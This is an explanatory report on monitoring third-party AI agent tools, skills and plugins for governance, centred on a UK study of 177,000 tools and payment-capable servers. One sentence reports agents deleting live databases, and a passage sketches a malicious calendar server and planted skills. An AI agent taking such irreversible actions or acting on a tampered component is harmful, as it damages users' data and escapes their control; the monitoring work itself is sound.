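# Monitoring third-party AI agent tools, skills and plugins across the ecosystem as a resource for governance

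## Agent components and the traces they leave

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools. A tool is a single function, such as "send email" or "read file". Third parties, meaning people and firms with no tie to the lab (the company that develops the model), publish many of these tools in open catalogues, along with written instructions for agents, and users install them by the million. Anything a third party publishes for agents to use is a component.

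Governments and labs have incomplete information about which components exist, how much agents use them and which ones do harm. An observatory, an organisation that collects such data across many catalogues and reports on it over time, might give them a better picture. That depends first on what evidence components leave and who holds it.

### Servers, skills and the rest

A language model without tools only produces text. To schedule a meeting, its user has to open the calendar, find a free hour and send the invitation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls the user the model's "hands". When the model has tools, this work is done by the host, the application in which the agent runs and which loads components. The Model Context Protocol project's documentation gives the coding assistant Claude Code and the chat application Claude Desktop as examples. The model outputs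 a request for a tool, the host carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

A host needs some way to learn what an outside program offers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that connecting M applications to N tools once took up to M × N separate integrations, so ten applications and a hundred tools could require a thousand. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that each application and tool would have to implement only one common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through this protocol. Developers now download the main software kits for building with MCP close to half a billion times a month, according to its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*. The MCP specification allows a server to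 run as a local process or a remote service, which greatly affects who can see it at work.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The only required file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, followed by ordinary prose. Li and colleagues describe how a skill loads. At start-up, the host puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's prompt. When a request looks relevant to a skill, the agent reads the full instructions. It opens further files or runs scripts only if those instructions point to them. When it runs a script, the model receives the output but not the source code.

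A server is a program the agent calls by naming a tool and supplying arguments of declared types. A skill is text the agent reads, and it can direct the agent to do anything the host permits. The skill format has an optional field where the author lists the tools a skill may use, but the standard does not require anyone to enforce this list. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's kit for building agents does not read it. Anyone cataloguing components can get a fair first idea of a server from its list of tools. A skill's declared fields give much less information, so a person or program has to read the whole text and the scripts.

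"Plugin" and "connector" are used more loosely. A plugin is now usually a bundle. In the open-source agent OpenHands, for example, one plugin can hold skills, MCP settings, commands and scripts that run at set moments. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023–24 were instead remote services that had to pass a review before entering OpenAI's store. A connector is typically an MCP server that the host's maker offers ready-made, so the user only has to log in. The publisher of any of these is whoever releases it. A registry is a public catalogue where people or hosts find or install components. A listing is a component's entry in one registry, and a component may have listings in several.

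*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agents as it stood in July 2026 and found that nine support skills and eight support MCP. The difference is due to Pi, whose documentation rejects MCP and recommends command-line programs with a README file. Ten of the eleven are coding agents, so the figures are weak evidence about other kinds, such as customer-service agents. Still, the four products in the set that come from model developers (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe) support both formats, and an observatory that followed only one format would miss much of what these agents load. OpenCode also searches Claude Code's skill folder, so a skill that a user installs for Claude Code is available in OpenCode too.

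### One calendar server, from publication to incident

On 5 December 2024 a developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub, the largest host of public code. The example comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), in which the UK government's AI Security Institute studied 177,000 agent tools. A similar server might have tools to list, create and move events.

A tool server's publisher puts the code in a public repository and uploads an installable package to a package index, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Anyone can then read the code, the publisher's account name and a dated history of changes on the code host, and each released version on the package index. If the publisher runs the server remotely, though, the public code may not match the running program, because the publisher can change that program without updating the repository.

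The next trace is the component's registry listing. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry holds metadata about publicly accessible servers and checks publishers' names against internet domain records. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*, which documents the lab's own registry, lists the fields of an entry: name, description, version, repository address, packages for local installation, addresses of remote versions, status, and dates of publication and update. Entries in the official registry generally stay fixed once published, except for the status, which may change to "deprecated" or "deleted". According to the Model Context Protocol project's guidance, "deleted" typically indicates that a server broke the moderation policy and may be spam, malware or illegal, so a change to this status is a first, coarse sign of trouble. Other registries can copy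 the entry and add user ratings, download counts or results from scanners, programs that label a component as suspicious or clean.

The official registry is a poor archive, however. It launched in September 2025 with no guarantee that its data would last (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and according to its documentation, the data may still be reset before general release. Anyone who wants to know next year what the registry showed today has to save a full, dated snapshot.

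The traces left by installation depend on where the calendar server runs. If it runs locally, the user's computer fetches the package, and the package index records the download and the internet address it came from. Stein used such addresses from PyPI to estimate where people use agent tools. If the server is remote, there is no download, and the host stores a web address and, after the user logs in, a permission. In both cases the best record of installation is the host's settings, which are kept on the user's machine or, in a firm that manages its computers centrally, by the employer. Whether the host's maker gets a copy depends on the product.

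Then the user types "move my meeting with Ana to Thursday", and the model outputs a request for the server's "move event" tool. In the sample message that Soria Parra and Delimarsky published with the current version of the protocol, such a request contains the tool's name, the arguments (here the meeting and the new day), and the name and version of the application that sent it. For remote servers, the tool's name also travels in a header outside the message body, so a company that routes its traffic through a gateway can count calls to each tool without reading their contents, such as users' calendar entries.

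The host and the server's operator can both record this call. The lab can too if it runs the model on its own machines, since the request and the result both pass through the model. Google receives the change to the calendar, but the code host, the registry and the package index receive nothing. If the server is local, its exchange with the host stays inside one computer, where no gateway can count it. The same July 2026 revision removed the session number that linked a series of messages, so reconstructing a whole task from single calls now requires either the host's log or a reference number that the server issues and the model passes back.

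A calendar skill would leave even fewer traces. The agent reads a file from the disk without contacting a server. The host may log that the agent opened the file, and a lab that runs the model receives the file's text as part of the prompt, but neither the model nor the lab receives a script's source code.

Suppose a later version of the calendar server adds an outside address to every invitation. (Attackers have planted harmful components in practice, including malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace.) The host's log looks normal because the server added the address after the model wrote its arguments. Google's records contain the extra guest, and the package index has the altered code, where a researcher could find it. A user may notice a stranger in a meeting and complain, a security firm may publish a warning, and the registry may set the status to "deleted". Deletion does not remove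 copies already installed. Li and colleagues note that skills also persist in other repositories and on users' machines after a marketplace removes them. They add that a user's approval applies to the skill's identity rather than to one version of its text, so it still holds after the skill is rewritten.

| Stage | Trace | Who holds it | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Code, history of changes, released versions | Code host, package index | Yes |
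| Listing | Name, version, addresses, dates, status | Registry | Yes |
| Installation | Downloads; entry in the host's settings | Package index; host, user's organisation | Download counts only |
| Tool call | Tool name, arguments, result, name of the host | Host, server operator, service behind the tool, lab if it runs the model, sometimes the organisation's gateway | No |
| Incident | Complaints, logs, warnings, change of status | User's organisation, security firms, registry, lab | In part |

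### Three kinds of data

The traces are publication data (what publishers release and registries list), use data (what people install and agents call) and incident data (what went wrong). Any of these data are telemetry when an organisation collects them automatically and repeatedly.

Publication, use and incident data differ most in how hard they are to get. An outsider with enough time and storage can collect publication data. Companies hold most use data, and the public part, download counts, does not show whether a component was called. Incident data is scattered among people who may not know that their information is related.

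Each kind of trace is of limited use without the others. A "deleted" status doesn't show whether five people or five hundred thousand ran the calendar server. A host's logs might show how many did, but only among its own users, and only if the logs record which version of the server was running. The sample tool call includes the calling application's version but not the server's, so matching calls to the bad release would also require the host's settings or the server operator's records. Much of an observatory's practical work is combining records in this way.

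### Why anyone would want them

A lab's tests before release mostly concern the model, but what an agent can do also depends on what its user connects to it. A copy of a model that can read a calendar poses different risks from a copy that can transfer money. According to Stein, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether misbehaviour turns into harmful action. Agents in ordinary commercial use have deleted live databases, which they could do only because they had tools for making irreversible changes. A financial supervisor might therefore want to know how fast payment tools are spreading, and a lab might want to know which components its customers attach most often, so it can test its models with them.

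Components may also give early notice of tools that AI companies will later build into their own products. Anthropic built in a Google Calendar tool in April 2025 and OpenAI did so in August, four and eight months after an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub. This is a single example picked with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many published servers were never followed by a built-in tool.

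A more serious difficulty, evident in Stein's own material, is that counts of specialised components understate what agents can do. ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, but also through a general browser tool with the user's password, or by running code with an access key. An agent with a browser can move a meeting without a calendar component. The gap between counts and capabilities may widen as general tools improve. A supervisor can learn something from a rise in payment components, but a low count is weak evidence that few agents can make payments.

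### Where the idea came from

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "visibility" for information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. It examined three ways to get this information: identifiers that show an agent took an action, and possibly which agent; monitoring that flags bad behaviour as it happens; and logs of an agent's inputs and outputs. It noted that when the company running an agent and the provider of a tool log the same call, the company learns about the tool's effect on the agent, while the provider learns about the effects of the tool itself. The paper did not call for immediate adoption, partly because records of what an agent does may amount to records of its user's life, and partly because people who run agents on their own hardware would escape most of these measures. Progress since then has been uneven. Software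 can log its own actions far more thoroughly than a human assistant would, yet *Governing AI Agents* (2025) still judged visibility to be limited. MCP requests now name the application that sends them, which is a limited form of identification. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) still listed a standard way for servers to recognise and trust an agent's identity as something to be built.

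Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) made the case for government involvement the same year in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They wanted governments to link three kinds of information: how businesses build models into products, which the companies hosting the models mostly know; how people use those products, which the application developers know; and incidents and wider effects, which outside observers are often better placed to find. They drew partly on drug regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration connects population-wide monitoring with individual doctors' reports and can change a warning label or withdraw a drug as a result. They suggested asking companies for figures including the degree of tool use in AI applications, though firms may regard their choice of tools as proprietary. Monitoring can start earlier for third-party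 components, because they are usually public before anyone installs them. Merlin Stein, the lead author, went on to build a monitor of this public stage, the UK study of 177,000 tools, which covers publication and downloads. Records of the tool calls themselves remain with the companies that he and his co-authors wanted governments to ask.

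## Choosing the questions: what the UK's monitor of 177,000 tools could answer

An observatory could count almost anything about components, but many of the counts would be useless. It helps to start with a decision someone has to make and work back to the number that might change it.

The Bank of England, which is responsible for the stability of the UK's financial system, will have to make decisions of this kind. The Bank's *Financial stability in focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) set out its Financial Policy Committee's plan to track the risks that AI poses to the system as they develop. Later that year, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, listed rules that authorities might adopt for agents that handle money, including a compulsory register of the wallets that agents control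 and caps on how much those wallets can pay.

Each rule requires different data. Setting a sensible cap requires knowing how much money agents move. A register is only worthwhile if there are enough such wallets and the authorities can find out who runs them. Before assigning staff to either, the Bank would want to know whether anyone is building ways for agents to pay. Public data can help answer this last question, which was the main example in Stein's study, published in March 2026. The study grew out of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Bank, and the work on payments was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities.

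### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README (the introductory page) and have at least one star, which is roughly a user's bookmark. He added servers from Smithery, a large registry, and from two well-known lists, for a total of 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates and entries without stars, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation, unrelated code and servers that did not clearly describe any tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, about nine per server.

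The model read what publishers wrote about their servers and did not run the code. It read each description only once, as it stood on 1 October 2025 for servers created before that date and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. Stein based his timeline on each server's creation date, so a server from December 2024 that gained a payment tool the following summer would count as a payment server from December 2024. The data are better evidence of which tools existed at the end of the study than of when they appeared.

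To estimate use, Stein looked for monthly download counts on npm and PyPI and found them for 3,854 servers, about one in five, which hold 42,498 of the tools. The counts leave out servers that run only remotely and ready-made connectors that users switch on in Claude's chat application. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect developers trying out tools.

The model then labelled each tool's "direct impact", Stein's term for whether it is a perception, reasoning or action tool. Perception tools read something, such as a database or a web page. Reasoning tools analyse or plan. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also labelled each server's generality. A narrow-purpose server works in one defined environment, such as the payment service Stripe, while a general-purpose server gives access to an unbounded one,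 such as the web or a whole computer.

People with graduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of these labels without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the labels for direct impact and 72% of those for generality. Percentages like these flatter a classifier, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Stein therefore reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

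kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Direct impact scored 0.7 and generality 0.3. If 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.3, chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement, so the labellers achieved only 12 of the 40 percentage points possible above chance. For direct impact, they achieved about 44 of 63. These figures are rough because Stein sometimes describes kappa as agreement among people rather than between people and the model. Still, the split between reading and acting deserves much more trust than the split between narrow and general. Since a few servers account for most downloads, an observatory could check those servers' labels by hand.

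### What the downloads show

Action tools rose from 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein examined servers from registered companies separately to see whether the trend went beyond hobbyists, and there the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that operate a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Action tools make up only 36% of listed tools, so counting listings alone would understate how much they are used.

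Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, though this increase depends on the weaker set of labels.

Some figures differ between the paper and Stein's blog summary, or within the paper. The blog summary starts the action series at 24%. The paper gives the United States' share of downloads as about half in the introduction and 57% in the conclusion, and China's as 5% in one place and 11% in another. This may be partly because one breakdown covers all tools and another only action tools, but that doesn't explain the 57%. The map of action tools covers 528 servers on PyPI, whose users are mostly in Western countries, and it assigns each download to the country of the internet address that fetched it. If a German firm's coding agent runs in an American data centre, its downloads count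 as American. These data can show at most that the United States accounts for about half of downloads on a mostly Western index, so a regulator that needs a national figure should get it elsewhere.

Stein also tried to measure how much is at stake when agents act. He matched tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US government database that includes workers' ratings of how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money. Most action tools matched occupations in the middle of the scale, but finance had more of them than its high rating would predict. The ratings apply to whole occupations, however, rather than to individual tools. Stein found that medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. A count of tools in high-stakes occupations would therefore be a poor basis for deciding which tools need human approval.

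### One install, every tool

The claim that action tools are 65% of use depends on the assumption that each install of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. Stein counted use this way because downloads do not show which tools an agent called.

If a server has one tool that writes and nine that read, and people download it 1,000 times, the method counts 1,000 "action" uses and 9,000 "perception" uses, so action makes up 10%. The method gives this figure however often agents call each tool. If agents called the writing tool 5,000 times and the nine reading tools 1,000 times in total, the true share of action would be 83%. If they never called the writing tool, it would be zero.

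The result also depends on how finely publishers divide their tools. A browser server with separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling adds three action uses per install, while one that combines them in a single tool adds one, though agents can do the same work with either. In Stein's figures from Smithery, which counts server uses, scientific research accounts for 23% of uses, but only 6% once each use is multiplied by the number of tools on the server.

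Stein reads each description only once, so the mix of tools within a server never changes in the data, and the whole rise from 27% to 65% comes from people downloading different servers. Developers have turned towards servers rich in action tools, and a lab could reasonably respond by testing its models with more of them. But the rise is not evidence that 65% of agents' tool calls change anything.

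The assumption matters little for some questions. On 84% of servers, all the tools belong to a single field of work, so which tool the agent called rarely affects Stein's estimate of how much use is for software. That estimate is 90% if he counts servers and 94% if he counts tools. Generality is a property of the whole server, so it doesn't vary between a server's tools, although servers with more tools may still get more weight. The assumption affects estimates of direct impact most, because most servers offer both reading and writing tools.

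Others have already dropped the qualification when repeating the number. Stein's own abstract calls it a share of "total usage", and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, uses the same word. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) presents it as the proportion of tools that can modify their environment. A regulator who relied on that version would think nearly two thirds of available tools can do this, when the true figure is 36%. An observatory could make this mistake less likely by publishing the number under a more literal name, such as "action tools as a share of tools on downloaded servers".

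### How many ways to pay

The most relevant result for the Bank is that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This increase sounds alarming and needs careful interpretation.

The number of public tools rose about 36-fold over the same months, from 4,888 to 177,000, while the number of payment servers rose about 34-fold. Comparing servers with tools is crude, but the figures suggest that payments grew roughly in step with everything else. The Bank can see that agents clearly have more ways to pay, but the count provides little evidence that payments are becoming a larger part of what people build for agents. An observatory could have made this visible by reporting payment servers as a share of all servers, as well as their number.

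It is also unclear what the 1,578 servers can do. The model scored each server from 0 to 4:

- 0: no payment function
- 1: shows information, such as past payments
- 2: creates a payment request or link
- 3: pays through a service such as PayPal
- 4: pays directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency

Stein describes the 1,578 in the text as servers that can execute payments, which would mean scores of 3 and 4. The chart caption describes them as servers with any payment tools, which could include some that only display an invoice. Servers that can execute payments pose very different risks from those that only display an invoice.

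Labelling errors could also matter. People agreed with 83% of the payment labels, with a kappa of 0.42. Payment servers are only about 8% of the total, so even a low error rate among the rest would produce many false payment labels. If the model wrongly labelled 4% of the other servers as payment servers, some 700 of the 1,578 would be mistakes, and that number would grow with the catalogue. There are also errors in the other direction, because Stein instructed the model to assume that a server with almost no documentation does not handle payments.

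The kind of payment may be more informative than the number. Stein found a trend towards servers that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency, where transactions are harder to reverse and less regulated. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, had found something similar with an earlier version of the data. It sorted more than 1,000 finance-focused servers, drawn from 27,899 listings, into five levels of autonomy. Servers that can execute transactions made up a growing share of new releases between December 2024 and July 2025, with the sharpest increase in the last month. Growth in the whole catalogue cannot explain a rise in share. AISI did not check whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed. It also described its material as "usage data", although the chart counts newly published servers.

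Evidence from outside the catalogue suggests that use of the payment tools lags well behind their availability. In *Agents of change*, a speech in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that consumers and merchants had so far mostly used agents for recommendations. People still made the payments themselves, though companies were working to automate that step (Breeden, 2026). Stein's count can show that many payment servers exist, but it provides almost no information about how many payments agents make.

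### Where the method runs out

Agents can use general-purpose tools to pay without a payment server, just as they can use a browser to move a meeting without a calendar component. Desktop Commander, one of the worked examples that Stein gave the model, lets an agent run programs and control a mouse and keyboard, but its payment score is 0.

Stein proposes monitoring skills as well. A browser tool doesn't show what an agent is buying, but a skill with instructions for booking train tickets through a browser does. This seems a promising way to recover some of the lost detail if people publish their skills, though a company will probably keep the instructions for its own purchasing department private.

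The same goes for private tools in general. A bank that builds a server for its own agents has no reason to put it on GitHub, so Stein treats his results as a lower bound. He expects that some higher-stakes tools exist only in private. Agents may also pay by other routes. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) describes several new protocols made for agents at online checkouts, and a payment through one of them may never involve a server in Stein's dataset. Stein suggests looking for traces of those protocols in future work.

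The last limit is that Stein's method, as he accepts, "will cease to be useful" if agents build their own tools as they need them. An agent that can write a reliable tool for a single task has no need to publish it or to install anyone else's. Stein found that the share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month, such as a coding assistant named as co-author of a change, rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. So far this has meant more data, because developers publish what their assistants write. If agents stop relying on public tools, however, downloads could fall even as agents do more. An observatory should therefore compare downloads with other evidence of agent activity, so that it doesn't mistake a fall in downloads for a fall in use.

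### Which source for which question

Stein compares public tools with three other sources: web scraping, interviews and surveys of regulated companies, and usage data held by the companies that provide models or agents. He judges them on how early they show a trend, how much they cover, how precisely they identify users, and how easy they are to get. The comparison can instead start from the questions a financial supervisor might ask.

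| Question | Source to try first | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Are publishers building ways for agents to pay? | Public tools | Private tools; whether agents make any payments |
| Which companies are announcing agents that pay? | Web scraping | Technical detail; anything unannounced |
| Do banks let agents make payments, and under what controls? | Interviews and compulsory surveys | Recent changes; firms the supervisor does not question |
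| How often do agents call payment tools? | Usage data from providers | Sensitive uses that providers do not monitor |

Stein illustrates the differences with agent wallets from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A server for them appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official one followed in April. Coinbase announced the wallet on its website in mid-2025. Agent wallets had not yet appeared in surveys of financial firms when Stein wrote. Providers' logs might have shown agents using the wallet, but only after people had started using it, and only to someone with access to the logs.

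This is one well-chosen case, and public tools won't always come first, because a company can build a product privately and announce it before any public component exists. But surveys are slow. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, surveyed firms about AI in 2019 and 2022, and again for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The next survey was due in 2026, and almost all of MCP's history up to Stein's study falls between the 2024 and 2026 surveys.

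Surveys can provide information that counting tools cannot, though. A supervisor can require a bank to say whether its agents make payments, who approves them and what happens when one goes wrong. Provider data are better for measuring how often agents use a tool, and can link that use to groups of customers, but Stein expects that providers do not monitor the highest-stakes uses. A bank running a model on its own machines would be one example.

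None of the four sources directly measures how much money agents move, which the Bank would need to know to set a cap. For that, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated they are in particular markets or hours, and whether they tend to act alike. Payment systems and trading venues would have to supply those figures, and they would first need a way to tell an agent's transaction from a person's.

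The sources work best in sequence. A jump in the number of servers that send cryptocurrency is easy to detect but proves little on its own. It can still give a supervisor reason to add a question to the next survey or ask a few providers for data. Stein recommends using the monitor this way, as an early scan that guides more targeted requests.

### What the Bank has done since

AISI used the data to build a dashboard that includes monthly installs from November 2024 to February 2026. It is less clear what the Bank has done with the monitor.

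The Financial Policy Committee discussed AI agents the same month the study appeared. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), members considered the current size and direction of each risk from advanced AI, and whether the data existed to monitor it often enough. They found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but thought the risks were likely to grow, perhaps quickly. They asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

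Stein's data are mainly useful for judging where the risk is heading. They cannot show how far regulated firms have adopted agents. To find that out, the committee backed another round of the survey and more intelligence-gathering in the markets. The committee did not mention the tool monitor, and neither did Breeden when she described the Bank's monitoring to Parliament's Treasury Committee a few days later. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) listed the survey, roundtables with firms, a consortium of outside experts and meetings with market participants. But she also wrote that the Bank was working closely with AISI to understand the risks frontier AI agents pose to financial stability, so staff may well have used the monitor without saying so in public.

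The next decisions need different evidence. In her June speech, Breeden said the main issues for regulators were how users give agents consent to pay, who is liable when a payment is wrong or fraudulent, and how to keep rival protocols from splitting the market. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents. A count of servers could help show how soon those rules will matter, but officials will need to know how people authorise payments in practice, and what goes wrong when they do, to write them.

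## Finding the components and following them over time

Stein's monitor contained 19,388 MCP servers. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, counted 124,267. The two lists also differ in what the tools are for. Software development and other IT work make up 67% of Stein's tools, while Tang and colleagues place 85% of theirs outside software development, in fields such as finance, media and healthcare. The studies' different categories probably explain part of the gap, but Tang and colleagues also collected listings from 17 registries and kept the unstarred projects that Stein left out. A supervisor asking how far agent tools have spread beyond software would get nearly opposite answers from these two carefully made lists, so anyone who commissions or judges a census needs to know how it was compiled.

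### Where to look

The 17 registries range in size from 199 records in the marketplace of the coding assistant Cline to 137,327 on mcpmarket.cn. Chinese operators run six of the registries, which supply 52% of all the records. A census that left out these six would probably miss a smaller share of the servers than of the records, because registries list many of the same projects.

Some registries are easy to copy. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole official MCP registry through its public interface in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers. The interface accepts a date and returns only the entries updated since then, so a monitor can update its copy without downloading everything again. Other registries are harder to copy because they offer only web pages, cap the number of results or show CAPTCHAs. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (Guo, Hao and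 colleagues, 2025) introduced a crawler, MCPCrawler, that spread its requests over many IP addresses and varied its search words, which brought in 18% more entries. A regulator that may later need the registry operators' cooperation should ask them for a data feed instead of working around their limits.

Code hosts also set limits, and GitHub's search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query, far too few for a census. In *Malicious Or Not*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) therefore used GHArchive, a public archive of daily GitHub activity, to find 546,512 repositories whose titles or activity suggested they contained skills. They then copied these repositories and looked for SKILL.md files. This method also finds skills that no registry lists.

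The official registry lists servers but has no field for tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contains them. Tang and colleagues had to extract tool definitions from source code, which gave 1,328,233 tools.

### Which entries to discard

About half of the entries that Guo and colleagues collected from six registries in 2025 were valid. Their paper gives the count as 8,656 of 17,630 in one place and 8,401 of 17,313 in another. The crawler excluded repositories with only a first commit and an empty README, unmodified templates, unmodified copies of other projects, and projects with no activity for 12 months. It flagged very small projects for review. When the researchers checked 500 entries by hand, they agreed with 93.5% of the crawler's decisions about which servers were invalid.

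Tang and colleagues kept 89% of their records, but they required only a reachable repository with executable code, so the figure doesn't show that registries had improved since 2025. "Valid" has no agreed meaning, so percentages from two studies can be compared only after checking what each study counted as valid.

The 12-month rule suits a study of how active the ecosystem is, but it would be a mistake in an observatory. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven GitHub repositories that a stranger could take over by registering an account name the owner had given up. Registries still listed 121 skills that pointed to these repositories, one of which had 2,032 downloads. A neglected component that people still install deserves extra attention. It is safer to keep every entry, label it as inactive, empty or copied, and let each analysis apply its own filter.

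Requiring source code also excludes working remote services that don't publish their code. Tang and colleagues collected 10,338 records from Smithery but could use only 2,906. Smithery hosts servers itself, so many of the missing records may be for such services.

### Merging the copies

After cleaning their data, Tang and colleagues had about three listings for each distinct project. They merged listings that led to the same repository, which is quick but also merges different components stored in the same repository. Kraishan's 14,353 servers with readable code came from 13,051 repositories, so this method would lose about 9% of the servers. It would not work for skills, because the 157,191 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found through the Skills.sh registry came from 9,431 repositories.

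Researchers downloaded 296,389 skills from three registries and GitHub, then removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which left 238,180 unique skills. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. Because the researchers computed each hash from the complete skill folder, a copy with one corrected typo still counts as a separate skill.

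*MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also looked for near-copies. It standardised repository addresses, compared the text of code and configuration files, grouped similar servers and kept one from each group. This gives a better idea of how many different servers publishers have written, but it can hide harmful ones. If an attacker copied a popular server and changed one line, the harmful copy would be grouped with the original and could be dropped. An observatory should store the hash of every copy and record the group separately.

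| Census | Collected | Left | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | 17,313 | 8,401 | Empty, abandoned, template and unchanged copied projects |
| Wu and colleagues, December 2025 | 129,059 | 56,053 | Copies and near-copies |
| Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | 296,389 | 238,180 | Exact copies of skills |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | 113,927 | 64,611 | Duplicate servers |
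| Tang and colleagues, October 2026 | 414,733 | 124,267 | Unusable repositories, then repeated ones |

The July 2026 figures come from *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by the MCPZoo team, which got more than 37,288 of the servers to run. Between the two MCPZoo releases, the number of collected servers fell by 12%, while the number of distinct servers rose by 15%. Registries were growing at the time, so the fall more likely reflects a change in collection or cleaning than a shrinking supply. An observatory will also improve its methods, and it can keep its series comparable only if it stores the raw snapshots and runs the new rules on the old data.

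### Servers without a package

Registries list many remote servers that searches of package indexes and code hosts can miss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, found 49,562 entries in the official registry on 24 October 2026, of which 31,326 had a usable remote address. The registry had more than doubled since Kraishan's count in August. Publication dates support this growth. In a random sample of the remote entries, 581 of the 991 with a retrievable history first appeared after late August.

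*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used FOFA and Shodan, search engines that scan internet addresses and store the responses, to find unlisted servers. Searches for traces of MCP gave 28,715 candidates. The researchers sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 replied properly. They checked 100 of these replies by hand and found one false match. The number of separate services is smaller, because one service can answer at several addresses. Of 1,118 servers that the team examined more closely, 387 were redundant.

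This test is already out of date. The July 2026 revision of MCP dropped the opening message, and 29 of the 1,000 servers that Wang and colleagues contacted in October responded only to its equivalent in the new protocol. For now, a census has to send both messages, and it will have to update its test whenever the protocol changes.

An outsider can find a server without being able to see its tools. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried 179 listed addresses and reached 76, of which 63 required a login before showing anything. Most of that small sample came from Smithery, which requires a login for the servers it hosts. Of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found by scanning, 41% showed their tools to anyone. An observatory can count servers behind a login, but it needs an account or the operator's help to learn what they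 do.

It is also hard to tell when a remote server has gone. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched eleven sources for servers, including public logs of website certificates, where a name containing "mcp" can reveal one. Of 464 servers confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 were missing three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers putting up short-lived servers. But confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464 in the three days before 21 July, while candidates grew by only 13%, so much of the change may come from the measurement itself.

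Wang and colleagues got a much lower figure by contacting the same 1,000 registry entries twice, a month apart. Of the 960 they could reach in October, 85 (9%) were unreachable in November. Registry entries may be more stable than servers found by scanning. Six of the 40 entries that were unreachable in October were back in November, so an observatory should record a failed attempt as "no response on this date" and try again before reporting a closure.

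### How many are missing?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two lists of components:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

The table of skills in *Malicious Or Not* shows 142,674 unique skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh. The researchers also downloaded 17,611 skills from a third registry, SkillsDirectory, but only 3,923 of these were new, which leaves an overlap of about 13,688.

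142,674 × 17,611 ÷ 13,688 ≈ 183,600

This is supposed to estimate all skills, found and unfound, yet Holzbauer and colleagues already had 238,180.

The formula assumes that a skill on one list is no more likely than any other skill to be on the second. This assumption fails because registries copy one another and point to the same repositories. Skills.sh also adds a skill when someone installs it with the registry's command-line program and telemetry is switched on, so well-known skills are easily added and may well be on other lists too. These links between lists make the overlap too large and the estimate too small. Comparing registries also can't reveal the many skills that aren't listed anywhere.

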